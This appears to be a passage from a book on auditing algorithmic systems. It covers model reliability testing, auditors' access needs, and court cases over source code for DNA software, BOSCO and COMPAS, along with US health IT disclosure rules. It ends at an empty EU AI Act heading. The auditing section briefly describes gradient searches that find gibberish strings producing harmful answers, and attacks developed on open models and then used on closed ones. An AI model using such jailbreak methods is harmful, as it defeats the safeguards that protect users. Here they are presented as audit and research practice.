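### Right once or right every time

A language model may answer a question correctly one time and wrongly the next. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measures how often this happens with questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The exam, from Google, has 544 questions in 136 families, each made up of an original question and three variations. To pass a family, a model has to answer all four questions correctly on each of four attempts, for a total of 16 correct answers.

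The five best of the 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but they passed only 85.8% of the families on average. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, answering 97.8% correctly on a single try and passing 92.4% of families (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 passed 73.7% of families, and the weakest model passed 18.6%.

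Astra's errors must have been concentrated in particular families. If they had fallen at random across all the questions and attempts, Astra would have passed only about 70% of the families (0.978¹⁶), but it passed many more.

A single test run can't show whether a model's errors are random or consistent. If a hospital's model reads 98 of 100 letters correctly, it may misread the same two letters every time, or it may misread any letter one time in 50. The hospital can catch most random errors by running each letter twice and looking for disagreements, but if the model always misreads the same letters, both runs will give the same wrong answer. Staff can find out which is happening by running a sample of letters several times, and by changing the layout or wording of some of them without changing the facts.

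The exam makes models look worse at easy tasks than they generally are, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models got it wrong in a trial. The exam also doesn't show that people are more consistent than models. Human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, lower than the best models' scores.

Visual errors accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and longer reasoning helped much less with these than with text. The hospital should therefore report results for scanned letters separately from those for typed ones. Rojas (2026) points out in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that small error rates matter more in tasks with many steps. If each step is right 97% of the time and errors are independent, a task with 23 steps will go wrong slightly more than half the time.

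### What auditors can do with more access

As Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) point out in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, a test can prove that a model sometimes fails, but no finite number of tests can rule out failure on other inputs without further assumptions. The calculation for 3,000 letters assumes that future letters will resemble the tested ones. This is reasonable for referral letters from the same clinics, but much less so for a bank, whose applicants may look for inputs that exploit the model's weaknesses.

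The table shows what an auditor needs for the main checks that Casper and colleagues discuss.

| Check | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|
| Measure error rates on known cases, or try by hand to make the model fail | Permission to send inputs |
| Use the probabilities of possible answers to guide the search for failures | Those probabilities |
| Calculate which changes to an input would make the model fail | The weights, or a service that runs the calculation on them |
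| Look inside the network for signs of a particular concept | The same |
| Train the model a little further to see whether suppressed abilities return | The same |
| Look for missing groups or harmful material in the training data | The training data |
| Judge the developer's choices and avoid repeating its tests | Documentation and internal test results |
| Reuse the developer's training methods without rebuilding them | Source code and training settings |

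An auditor with the weights can use gradients to search for failures systematically. In language models, this search sometimes finds gibberish strings that cause harmful answers, which a human tester would be very unlikely to try. Auditors without the weights can still use some of these results. Casper and colleagues note that several of the most effective attacks on closed models such as GPT-4 were developed on an open model and then tried on the closed one.

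They also describe an auditor who wants to know whether a model adapts its answers to a user's politics. With black-box access, she can only collect examples. If she can examine the network and finds nothing in it that distinguishes conservative users from liberal ones, she has stronger evidence that the model treats them alike. She will probably seldom get such a clear result, because a capable model is likely to register a plain statement of the user's politics. She would then still have to find out whether that information affects the answer.

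Documents and data can be as useful as code and take less technical skill to inspect. An auditor who knows that the developer used an unrepresentative group of people to produce training examples can test for biases the group may have introduced. Researchers who examined widely used training datasets found hateful material and images of child abuse that others had overlooked.

In 2021, while lobbying the European Union about its AI Act, Google argued that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to source code, such as auditing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this unsubstantiated. The history of DNA software gives Google some support on ordinary accuracy, since use and testing revealed most of the known faults in STRmix. But an auditor may need to establish more than how a system performs on chosen cases.

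For most hospitals, a good local test and honest documentation are probably more useful than access to the model's weights. Checks that need the weights are mainly for finding rare or deliberately provoked failures, and they require specialists whom a regulator or large vendor can afford more easily than a single hospital can.

### Access without handing over the model

Developers worry that auditors will leak their models. Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors could work at the developer's offices on secure machines, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency sends inspectors into nuclear facilities. Confidentiality agreements and rules against conflicts of interest, both used in financial auditing, would add protection. They add that a developer's own employees may be the greater risk, since competitors regularly try to recruit them.

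An auditor could also work remotely, through a service that runs her calculations on the weights but doesn't let her copy them. In one version, the developer gives her a mock model and mock data to build her tests on, then runs the tests on the real model.

Remote access is difficult to make safe because a harmless-looking result may reveal a weight. If an auditor knows that an activation is 2 and its product with a weight is 6, she can work out that the weight is 3. Casper and colleagues therefore want a procedure for settling disputes over which requests a developer may refuse. They describe the design of remote-access services as an open area of research.

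A customer can't tell from these arrangements which model answered her question. A provider could advertise the model that the auditors examined but use a cheaper one. One possible remedy is the kind of zero-knowledge proof described earlier for a bank's lending program, which the provider could use to prove that a given answer came from the weights it had committed to.

The obstacle is computing time. zkLLM, a system published in 2024, could take almost 15 minutes to prove a single run of a model with 13 billion weights, and many models in professional use are far larger. Later systems may be faster, but proving every answer would still take a lot of computing time.

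A hospital could reduce the time needed for proofs by requesting them for only a random sample of answers. The provider would have to commit to all its answers before learning which ones the hospital had chosen. If it had used the wrong model for 5% of them, a sample of 59 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of those answers. At 15 minutes each, the proofs would take about 15 hours.

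### Independent verification and the Caneiro case

Engineers often require independent verification and validation for software that could kill someone, such as an aircraft's controls. Verification checks that the software meets its specification, and validation checks that it is good enough for its intended use. The New Jersey Office of the Public Defender's *Proposed Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law* (2025) explains the difference with a bridge. A bridge that matches its blueprint passes verification, but it fails validation if tall boats have to get through and it cannot open.

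The developers have to start with written requirements that a tester can check, and link each test to a requirement and to the code that meets it. At the strictest level, the testers must be independent of the developers in their technical work, management and funding. Verification and validation can take up to half of a software project's budget.

The brief comes from *State v. Caneiro*, a case about whether a court should require this process for STRmix. New Jersey charged Paul Caneiro with murdering four members of a family found dead after a house fire in 2018. The private laboratory Bode and the state police had each used a version of STRmix on DNA evidence. The defence asked the court to exclude the results, arguing that nobody had independently verified and validated either version and that tests on known DNA mixtures could not make up for this.

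The Public Defender argued that such tests probably run only a small part of the code, and that software that works for one input may fail for a similar one. A crane that can lift 100 pounds can lift 10, but a program that handles paperwork for boats may fail on red boats or on owners with long names. Most of the testers either developed STRmix or were laboratories that wanted to use it.

The defence's best argument was that a complex mixture has no single correct likelihood ratio to compare with the program's, and that nobody can repeat all the calculations by hand. If STRmix gives 100,000 for a known contributor when its method should give 10,000, the result still looks like a success.

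This is right about a single result, but tests on many people can also check the size of the ratios. If the program's probabilities are correct, its ratios for people who did not contribute should average 1. To see why, multiply each possible ratio by the chance of getting it when the person did not contribute, and add up the results:

Σ Pr(E | Hd) × [Pr(E | Hp) / Pr(E | Hd)] = Σ Pr(E | Hp) = 1

No more than one non-contributor in 1,000 should therefore get a ratio of 1,000 or more, because a larger share would push the average above 1. A laboratory that finds many more knows that its ratios are too high. The check works only on average, so it would not expose a mistake in one defendant's ratio.

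The Monmouth County Prosecutor replied that testing with known samples is the universally accepted way to validate such software. ANSI/ASB 018 requires laboratories to do this and to compare simple results with calculations by hand or by another program. A study by 31 laboratories covered 2,825 DNA mixtures and made more than 28 million comparisons with people who had not contributed to them. On whether the testing was independent, the prosecutor asked who else would do so much work. A defence expert had estimated that the state police alone spent thousands of hours on their tests.

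The 28 million comparisons are less reassuring than they sound because they reused the same 2,825 mixtures. A fault that depended on an unusual feature of a mixture had only 2,825 chances to appear. If it affected one mixture in 10,000, the comparisons had about a 75% chance of missing it.

The defence also argued that its own code reviews could not replace independent verification. Nathan Adams, who had found the hidden function in FST, spent three days with one version of STRmix but could not get the code to run. He declined to review the other version, saying that people cited such partial reviews as proof that the program was reliable. Paul Martin, a computer scientist, read both versions and thought the code "quite good", but did not examine it while running. The Public Defender said it could not afford full verification.

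In March 2025, after twelve days of testimony and argument, Lemieux admitted the evidence. He held that IEEE 1012, the engineering standard the defence relied on, was voluntary, and that the laboratories had met the standards written for DNA work. He considered whether STRmix had been reliably validated, not whether the organisation that validated it was sufficiently independent. He also refused to class STRmix with aircraft controls, whose failure can do harm before anyone can intervene, because a DNA result reaches a jury through an expert whom the defence can cross-examine.

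Lemieux observed that the defence's computer scientists had called a comprehensive code review essential but none had completed one, and this counted against the defence. Adams had not told the developers that he was stuck, whereas Martin had asked for help with a similar problem and got it. Lemieux gave Adams's opinions minimal weight and Martin's significant weight, though he thought Martin's were mostly superficial impressions.

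Cross-examination is a weak safeguard against a ratio that is wrong but plausible, because a lawyer needs some reason to suspect it. Lemieux also wrote that verification has nothing to do with whether a program functions reliably. FST is a good counterexample, because checking it against its published method would have exposed the function that discarded evidence. But Lemieux was deciding whether a jury could hear the results, which is a lower standard than good engineering practice. John Buckleton, a STRmix developer and prosecution witness, conceded at the hearing that the program's software documentation "needs a step up".

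## When may a vendor keep the code secret?

The defence in *State v. Caneiro* could read STRmix's code under supervision because its developers allow this. Other vendors refuse access, usually because they regard their code as a trade secret. A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors don't have it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. When a vendor refuses, a court has to decide whether the claim to secrecy outweighs someone else's need to check a result. Judges have reached different conclusions, largely because they disagree about what the code would add to tests and documentation.

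### Wexler's case against a trade-secret privilege

A privilege is a rule that lets someone withhold relevant evidence from a court. In 2015 a California appeals court applied one to TrueAllele, the DNA-mixture program made by the Pittsburgh company Cybergenetics. Prosecutors had charged Martell Chubbs with a murder committed in 1977. The trial judge excluded the TrueAllele evidence because the company would not hand over its source code. The appeals court reversed that decision, using a test from a civil lawsuit over a tyre that required Chubbs to first show why he needed the code.

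The legal scholar Rebecca Wexler thinks this was probably the first time an American court had upheld such a privilege in a criminal case. In *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets* (2018), she argues that no court should. Trade-secret law exists to stop competitors from taking a company's ideas, and a defendant is not a competitor. Judges can already reject requests that are irrelevant or too burdensome, and can order anyone who sees a secret not to disclose it. A privilege therefore matters only when the evidence is relevant, the request is reasonable and the vendor still wants to refuse. The privilege also requires defendants to explain why they need evidence they have never seen. Kevin Johnson's lawyers, for example, could not have identified the hidden function in New York's Forensic Statistical Tool (FST) before they had access to the program.

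Developers reply that testing, not reading code, shows whether a program is reliable. They add that the code may be a small company's main asset, that a leak cannot be undone, and that fewer companies would invest in such software if courts could force them to disclose the code. The risk of a leak is real, but the argument about investment looks weak, because STRmix is widely used even though defence experts can read its code. The argument about testing is better, and two American appeals courts have reached opposite conclusions on it in cases about TrueAllele.

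### *State v. Pickett*

In April 2017 two police officers in Jersey City saw two men fire into a group, killing one person and wounding a ten-year-old girl. They arrested Corey Pickett and another man nearby, and police recovered two guns and a ski mask. Ordinary DNA analysis linked Pickett to the mask, but the samples from the guns were not good enough for that method. Prosecutors sent the data to Cybergenetics, whose TrueAllele software identified Pickett as a source of DNA on one of the guns and the mask.

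New Jersey's courts had not yet accepted TrueAllele, so the trial judge held a hearing to apply the *Frye* test, which asks whether the relevant scientific field generally accepts a method. Mark Perlin, a co-founder of Cybergenetics, testified for two days. The defence asked for the source code before cross-examining him, and the judge refused.

In February 2021 the New Jersey Appellate Division overturned that refusal. The court counted computer science among the fields whose acceptance mattered, and thought the code would let Pickett's expert test whether the program "operates as intended". The judges relied on a 2016 report by the US president's science advisers, which called for independent checks of whether the methods behind such programs are valid and whether the software carries them out correctly. According to the court, nobody had done the second check for TrueAllele.

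The court also ruled that Pickett was entitled to records of the program's design, requirements, testing, bugs and changes. A reviewer needs the requirements to judge whether the code does what its makers intended. To get the same material, other defendants have to show a particular need, and the judge considers how specific the request is, how far expert testimony supports it and how to protect the company's secrets.

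Some of the court's examples were poor. Besides its mistake about STRmix, it overstated the case against FST by saying that a code review had shown the program to be unreliable and led to its removal. But the court's main point doesn't depend on these examples, since Pickett had reason to want an independent check of TrueAllele whatever had happened with other programs.

The same court dealt with police facial recognition in *State v. Arteaga* (2023). A search by New York police had identified Francisco Arteaga as a possible match for a robber, and witnesses then picked him out from photographs. Prosecutors did not plan to use the match as evidence. The court still ordered them to disclose information about the software and the search, because an unreliable search could have led the police to the wrong man.

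### *United States v. Anderson*

Five years after *Pickett*, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit reached the opposite result on the same program, TrueAllele, in *United States of America v. Hunter Ryan Anderson* (2026). Police had found a gun in a bag that also held Anderson's ID. The state laboratory could not determine whether the DNA mixture on the gun included his. TrueAllele calculated that the DNA evidence was 11.5 trillion times more probable if Anderson had contributed to the mixture than if another white person had. Anderson pleaded guilty to possessing the gun illegally but kept his right to appeal against the use of the TrueAllele evidence.

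The defence did not get the source code, but the government offered a good deal else:

- a computer running TrueAllele, with the DNA profiles from the case and about 27,000 others from a university laboratory
- the algorithm
- records of tests on the part of the program that separates the mixture and the part that calculates the ratio
- a log of changes to the code, including bug fixes

Cybergenetics had also run the profiles through five unaffiliated programs, and all of them gave similar ratios.

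The government cited 42 validation studies of TrueAllele. Eight had been peer-reviewed, and the government's expert, the founder of Cybergenetics, had co-written seven of those eight. The court thought a jury could hear about this in cross-examination, and gave more weight to the anonymous reviewers' independence. Their independence offers limited reassurance about the software, because peer reviewers normally assess a written paper, not the program's code.

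Under the federal *Daubert* test, courts consider, among other things, whether a method can be tested objectively. The court held that TrueAllele met this condition because the defence could have given it known mixtures and looked for wrong answers. Judge Emil Bove's opinion, joined by Judges Stephanos Bibas and David Porter, described source code as just the words and syntax that carry out the algorithm. Since the defence already had the algorithm, the court refused to authorise "a fishing expedition" through the code.

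This reasoning assumes that the code carries out the algorithm correctly, which a code reviewer would want to check. FST's published method, for example, did not mention the function that discarded evidence. But five other programs roughly matched TrueAllele's ratio in Anderson's case, which is strong evidence that the ratio did not come from a coding mistake peculiar to TrueAllele. Cybergenetics ran the comparison itself, and all six programs could share a wrong assumption, such as the number of people in the mixture, but reading TrueAllele's code would not have corrected that. The code would probably have added little in this case, even though the court's general reason for refusing it is weak.

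The court was less careful about error rates. A 2014 study by Perlin and others found that TrueAllele wrongly implicated someone in one in 20,000 comparisons. For a likelihood ratio as high as Anderson's, the government's expert put the error rate at about one in 146 trillion. Nobody could have measured a rate that low, because it would take about 440 trillion independent comparisons by the rule given earlier for tests without errors. The expert based the estimate on the likelihood ratio itself, so it can be no more reliable than the software that produced the ratio.

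The defence's figures were no better. One of its experts cited an industry average of six errors per thousand lines of code, which would mean about 1,000 errors in TrueAllele's 170,000 lines. But many coding errors do not affect the answer, and the defence did not identify any in TrueAllele that did.

The two courts also disagreed about which experts' acceptance matters. In *Anderson* the relevant experts were forensic DNA specialists. The court feared that if it included computer scientists, it would have to include them for every science that uses software. That burden is a reasonable concern, but a geneticist who can judge whether a statistical method suits DNA may have no training in checking whether a large program carries it out correctly.

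The rulings conflict partly because the judges faced different questions. The New Jersey court was deciding what Pickett could see before the hearing on reliability ended. The Third Circuit was deciding whether the evidence was reliable enough for a jury, and said that a *Daubert* hearing is not a way to obtain documents. It pointed to other rules that require prosecutors to disclose evidence, but those rules mainly cover what the prosecution holds and may not help a defendant when a private company keeps the code to itself.

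### Confidentiality orders

The usual compromise is a protective order, which the Appellate Division recommended in *Pickett*. It addresses most of the commercial objection, as long as it gives the defendant's experts enough time and suitable tools.

A protective order can also stop other defendants from learning what the experts found. In *United States v. Ellis*, a federal trial judge in Pennsylvania let defence experts read TrueAllele's code under such an order. One of them later testified for Anderson and said he would have liked more access. The Third Circuit counted it against Anderson that this expert had not named any relevant fault from his earlier review, and that Anderson had not asked the judge in *Ellis* to relax the order. The expert may have found nothing that mattered, but outsiders cannot tell because the review was confidential.

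FST shows the harm of secrecy more clearly. For more than a year, Johnson's experts could not discuss its code with other defendants whose cases had relied on it. A judge could reduce this problem by letting experts report faults to the laboratory and other affected defendants without publishing the code. Protecting a vendor's reputation is a poor reason to hide a fault from someone whom the fault may have helped to convict.

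### Proposed Rule 707

In both TrueAllele cases, an expert presented the program's results and could be cross-examined. A proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 would cover machine-generated evidence offered without an expert, for example when a police officer has run a program but cannot explain how it works. A judge could admit such evidence only if it met Rule 702's requirements for expert testimony, including sufficient data and reliable methods. The proposal exempts simple scientific instruments.

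The federal judiciary published the proposal for comment in August 2025, and the comment period closed in February 2026. It is not in force and, under the usual timetable for federal rules, could not take effect before December 2027. It would not have changed the result in *Anderson*, because an expert testified in that case. Its text also does not require anyone to disclose source code, so a judge who agreed with the Third Circuit could still rely on validation studies and a working copy of the program.

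### Explanations instead of code

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court held that the sentencing judge had not violated Eric Loomis's right to due process by considering his COMPAS score, even though the vendor kept the formula secret. The court reasoned that the score rested on Loomis's own answers and his public criminal record, which he could check for errors.

Checking the inputs is useful, but it would not reveal a mistake in the weights, such as the mistyped lactate weight in the invented sepsis score. The Wisconsin court seems to have thought that seeing the formula would give Loomis little more to dispute, and it did not consider this kind of error.

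The court did restrict how judges may use COMPAS. They may not rely on a score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. Reports that contain scores must carry warnings, including that the vendor has not disclosed how it weighs the factors and that some studies have questioned whether such tools rate too many minority offenders as high-risk. A judge who reads these warnings will know to be careful but still can't tell from them whether a particular score is too high. Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the outcome but wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS had been a significant problem.

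The EU Court of Justice took a more demanding approach in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. European data-protection law entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. The court held that people must receive an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Disclosing a complex formula would not be enough, because the customer could not understand it. Telling her how different data would have changed the result might satisfy the law.

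If a company says that the information includes trade secrets, it must give the material to a regulator or court, which weighs the interests in that case. A country may not rule out disclosure of such information in advance. This arrangement is sensible for a dispute about one decision. If the customer learns that a higher income would have got her the contract, she can check whether the company recorded her income correctly. But the company writes the explanation, and she cannot confirm that it is true. Only someone who sees the formula can confirm it, and a regulator or court may see the formula only if there is a dispute.

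### BOSCO

Spain gives vulnerable households a discount on their electricity bills, called the *bono social*. The ministry responsible for energy created BOSCO, the program electricity companies use to check whether an applicant qualifies. BOSCO belongs to the Spanish government rather than a company, and the people who demanded its code were not defendants.

After a change in the rules, existing recipients had to apply again by the end of 2018. Civio, a Madrid non-profit that investigates public bodies, worked with Spain's competition authority on an app that explained the complicated process and helped more than 300,000 people. Dozens of people then called to say that BOSCO had wrongly turned them down, according to Civio's *Being ruled through secret source code or algorithms should never be allowed* (2019). *The social value of the freedom to study source code*, by FSFE, a European group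 that campaigns for free software, describes one of them, a widowed pensioner. Her status entitled her to the discount even if her income was above the limit, but she had applied on the basis of income, and BOSCO automatically rejected her.

The government had expected 2.5 million people to receive the discount, but Civio reported in 2019 that only 1.1 million of 5.5 million potential recipients were getting it. FSFE instead reports that nearly 1.5 million were approved out of 4.5 million eligible. Software errors cannot explain the whole shortfall, since the difficult application process also put people off.

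In 2018 Civio asked the ministry for BOSCO's technical specification, test results, source code and anything else that would show how it worked, according to El Derecho's *El caso BOSCO ante la Sala Tercera del Tribunal Supremo*. The ministry did not reply, so Civio complained to Spain's transparency council, which in February 2019 ordered the ministry to release everything except the code. The council rejected the ministry's security arguments but accepted that the code was intellectual property.

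The released documents confirmed that BOSCO was turning down people who qualified, so complaints and documentation had been enough to find these errors. Civio still could not tell whether the code contained others. It could not easily test for them, because BOSCO based its decisions on official records and Civio, unlike the defence in *Anderson*, had no copy to run.

Civio sued for the code and lost twice, in 2021 and 2024. *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (2025), the Spanish Supreme Court judgment that finally decided the case, explains why. A government technology official had testified that an attacker who studied the code might discover a flaw nobody else knew about. Staff would not notice the attack, and no software patch would exist to stop it. The attacker could read or change records of applicants' incomes, disabilities and experience of gender-based violence, try to reach other government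 databases, or use the ministry's computers to mine cryptocurrency. A second expert, from the National Cryptologic Centre, claimed that opening any source code creates vulnerabilities.

The lower courts also held that a public body can own the copyright in a program just as a company can. They accepted the government's arguments that BOSCO was only a tool and that courts could still review the legality of decisions made with it. That remedy was of limited use because BOSCO gave no reasons, and the electricity company, not the ministry, applied the discount. El Derecho notes that a refused applicant would have had to complain under consumer law.

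At the Supreme Court's hearing in July 2025, Civio said it would settle for the lines of code that made the decision, so it could check them against the criteria in the law. The transparency council had already withdrawn from the case. In September the court ordered the government to release the source code.

The judges thought the code would let the public check whether BOSCO followed the law. According to Civio, they stressed that the program made decisions automatically and without giving reasons, and that one error could deny the discount to thousands of people, while an official's mistake on a form affects one person. They also noted that Spain had no independent authority to make sure such programs worked properly.

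The court said the government had shown only a "mere risk of potential harm" to intellectual property and had not explained what the harm would be. It gave copyright less weight because the state owned BOSCO and did not sell it. It objected to the security argument because, if opening code always counted as a danger, nobody could obtain any program's code. It said designers can usually foresee the risks and protect against them, and outside reviewers may find flaws the government has missed. It cited Radar Covid, Spain's contact-tracing app, as an example. It added that releasing the code would not release applicants' personal data.

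That last answer does not quite address the government's concern that a flaw in the code might give an attacker a way into data stored elsewhere. The benefit of outside review is also uncertain, as the Heartbleed flaw showed, and the court itself called that benefit hypothetical. The court was more convincing when it criticised the lower courts for accepting the experts' general warnings without weighing them against the public's interest in this particular program.

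The public's interest is weaker in some cases. FSFE mentions a Dutch case in which a volunteer asked for the code of an app that streams parliamentary debates, and lost. The app does not decide whether anyone gets a benefit, so keeping its code secret does much less harm.

Civio won the case, but according to the organisation, the government still had not delivered the code by the end of 2025, and enforcing the judgment became one of its goals for 2026. In August 2026, Civio's *Towards transparency of automated decisions*, a page that collects the documents from the case, still listed neither delivery of the code nor any findings from it. Spanish public bodies often fail to comply with transparency rulings, and Civio had documented more than 1,200 such cases between 2015 and March 2025.

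Other public bodies are resisting similar requests. *Hidden automated decisions for social services* (Vink, 2026) describes a €25,000 grant for Civio to document which bodies refuse to follow the BOSCO judgment and to choose two or three cases to take to court. In Galicia, Civio has already gone to the regional high court over an AI system that matches unemployed people with jobs. Civio's *La Comisión de transparencia gallega y la Xunta se niegan a compartir* (2026) reports that the regional government and its transparency commission refuse to share the model, arguing that publication would deprive them of their "return on investment" and create unspecified security problems. The Supreme Court was largely unpersuaded by similar arguments about BOSCO, but it was ruling on source code. If the Galician system learned from data how to match people with jobs, Civio will also need the model's weights.

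## What do laws and professional rules require vendors to disclose?

Civio needed seven years to get a court order for the code of one program. A doctor or banker deciding next week whether to rely on a model needs rules that require the vendor to supply information beforehand. American health care and the European Union have such rules, but most cover only documentation. EU law can also require access to source code and weights, but only for regulators and inspectors. In banking, actuarial work and legal practice, the rules mostly bind the professional, who has to get what information she can from the vendor.

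### HTI-1 and the model card

ONC, the US health technology office, certifies electronic record systems. Certification is voluntary for vendors, but hospitals need a certified system to take part in a Medicare programme that affects their payments, according to National Law Review. Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) reports that 99% of hospitals said they had a certified system in 2024, so a condition of certification affects almost every American hospital.

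ONC (2024) used this power in its HTI-1 rule, which set new conditions for software that supports clinical decisions. HHS (2023), ONC's parent department, called the conditions the first of their kind and said they would give clinical users a consistent, baseline set of information about algorithms.

From January 2025, a certified vendor that supplied a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, had to give users 31 facts about it, termed "source attributes" in the rule and known together as a model card. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), these covered who built the tool and who paid for it, its intended use and patients, its known risks, its training data, how well it had performed in tests, and how the developer would maintain it. The vendor also had to analyse and reduce the tool's risks and keep that work up to date.

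Some of these facts would have answered questions hospitals had about Epic's sepsis models. For example, a model card should include known limits such as Epic's advice to disregard scores from the first hour of care. Vendors had to disclose less about older tools that apply a rule from medical research. The required items in ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2025) include a citation of the research or guideline behind the rule and the name of whoever turned it into software.

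HTI-1 never required a vendor to disclose source code or weights. For some items, such as tests on outside data, a vendor with no information could say that none was available. That answer was still useful, because a hospital could see that the vendor had no outside test to show.

The duty to disclose depended on who supplied the tool rather than who built it. ONC's vendor guidance, *Decision support interventions*, explains that a health record company had to describe another firm's model if it explicitly offered that model to customers as part of its certified product. If a hospital bought a model separately or built its own, the health record company might not provide a model card.

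### HTI-5 and the end of the duty

ONC, then called ASTP/ONC, proposed to drop the model card requirement less than a year after it took effect. The proposal, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, was published on 29 December 2025 and would have removed 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria and revised seven. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* reports that the office's reasons for dropping the model card were a lack of demonstrated clinical utility and the White House's policy of deregulating AI.

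ONC's HTI-5 proposed rule drew more than 6,400 comments. The American Hospital Association supported much of the proposal but asked ONC to keep the decision-support criterion unchanged, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule*. California's attorney general also objected. Hospitals and clinicians complained that without standard disclosures they would have to vet AI tools themselves, according to Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026).

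The final rule drops the model card completely, although ONC gave way on many other points. It removes 14 criteria instead of the proposed 34, and it keeps the privacy and security criteria that the proposal would have removed. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (HTI-5), published on 28 October 2026, describes the rule as one that "reduces burden, offers flexibility to both developers and providers, and supports innovation."

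From 28 December 2026, this programme no longer requires certified vendors to provide the source attributes, let users view and change them, or manage the risks of their predictive tools. The duty to cite the research behind older, rule-based tools also ends then. Vendors may continue to do all of this voluntarily.

ONC's main reason was that developers reported that most clinical users did not engage with the information. Developers had an interest in saying so, since they paid for the model cards, but the report is believable. *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI* (Mingels and Penders, 2026) reanalysed interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands and found that the clinicians cared less about technical details than about how to act on a model's output.

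Low readership at the bedside is a weak reason to abolish the card, because the clinicians in the same interviews largely left questions of trust and accountability to their institutions. An institution can answer those questions only if somebody there knows how the vendor built and tested the model. According to Nonalgorithmic, some commenters on HTI-5 argued that the card's real readers were the hospital teams that choose, buy and oversee software. A doctor who never opens the card may still benefit because a committee read it and turned down a bad tool. Reports about clinical users can't show how often committees did this.

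ONC also argued that the cost of compliance discouraged investment. Pennic (2026) reports an estimated saving of $108.1 million a year in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*. The headline figure of $1.55 billion is the present value of saving that amount every year forever, discounted at 7%. Both figures cover the whole rule, including the 14 abolished criteria, so they do not show what the model card cost. ONC assumes that developers will spend the savings on innovation, so hospitals have little reason to expect lower prices.

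ONC's third reason was that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and for the federal rule against discrimination in health care. The FDA does not review many of the tools inside record systems. The discrimination rule requires hospitals and other providers to make reasonable efforts to find out which of their decision tools use race, sex, age or similar traits as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination. A hospital may need the vendor to tell it what the inputs are, but the rule does not require the vendor to do so. The model card was one way for hospitals to find out.

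For other abolished criteria, ONC reasoned that vendors would keep popular features without being required to. That is plausible for a field that records a patient's family history, which doctors want, but less so for model cards, since ONC itself argued against them on the grounds that few clinicians looked at them.

Hospitals can still ask for the same facts by contract. Nonalgorithmic advises them to write the 31 attributes into purchase agreements and require them again with every update. A large hospital system can probably insist on this, but a small rural hospital, which got the same model card as every other hospital under HTI-1, has less bargaining power. Hospitals will also have to do their own monitoring of the models.

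A Medicare pilot called WISeR shows the value of such monitoring. In six states, companies use AI to help decide whether Medicare will approve certain treatments in advance. Records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation obtained through a lawsuit show that the AI in Texas approved 62% of requests. Clinicians reviewed the rest and approved more than half of them, which raised the total to 84%. HTI-1 would not have revealed this, because it covered tools in certified record systems. The figures exist because someone recorded both the AI's answer and the final decision, which any hospital can do with its own alerts.

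ONC has said it may return to AI oversight in a later rule, HTI-6, which it could propose before the end of 2026. It is unclear whether that rule would include new disclosure duties.

### The FDA's test of independent review

The FDA can require evidence from a vendor only if the software counts as a medical device. In 2016 Congress excluded some decision-support software from that category, and the FDA explained how it applies the exclusion in guidance that it revised in January 2026. The software has to meet four conditions:

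1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart trace.
2. It displays or analyses medical information about a patient, or other medical information such as guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decision by offering recommendations.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that she does not have to rely primarily on the software.

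A vendor that meets all four conditions can sell the software without FDA review, so the fourth condition gives vendors a commercial reason to disclose information. That condition remains in place under HTI-5.

A program that applies a published guideline can easily meet the condition. If it recommends a blood thinner, it can show the doctor the guideline and the facts about the patient that triggered the advice. The doctor can read both and reach her own conclusion.

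In its guidance on software that supports doctors' decisions, the FDA asks vendors to explain in plain language, on the screen or in the accompanying documents, who the intended users and patients are, what inputs the software needs and how good their quality must be, how it works in general, what data the model is based on, and how it performed in validation. This applies however complex the software is and whether or not it is proprietary. The software should also tell the doctor about anything unusual in the case at hand, such as a missing test result. The FDA does not ask vendors in this guidance to give doctors source code or weights.

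With this information, a doctor can judge whether the model suits her patient and whether it was given the right facts. But she cannot retrace how it reached its recommendation, so it is doubtful that she has reviewed the "basis" as Congress meant it. The FDA's reading seems a reasonable compromise, because a stricter one would classify nearly every machine-learning model as a device. However, it allows a vendor to meet the test with good documentation even if nobody understands how the model works.

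The FDA does not think a professional can independently review a recommendation that she must act on immediately, so an alarm for a life-threatening emergency fails the fourth condition even if its documentation is excellent.

The 2026 revision relaxed the FDA's position on software that gives a single recommendation. The agency had previously treated such software as a device, because a doctor who sees only one option may simply accept it. It now says it does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

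Vendors of medical software decide for themselves whether it meets the conditions for exemption from FDA device regulation, and nobody checks before it goes on sale. If the software is a device that needs clearance, the vendor sends the FDA a design description, a risk analysis and test results. The FDA does not ordinarily ask for source code. It publishes a summary of what it cleared, and users get instructions.

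### The EU AI Act

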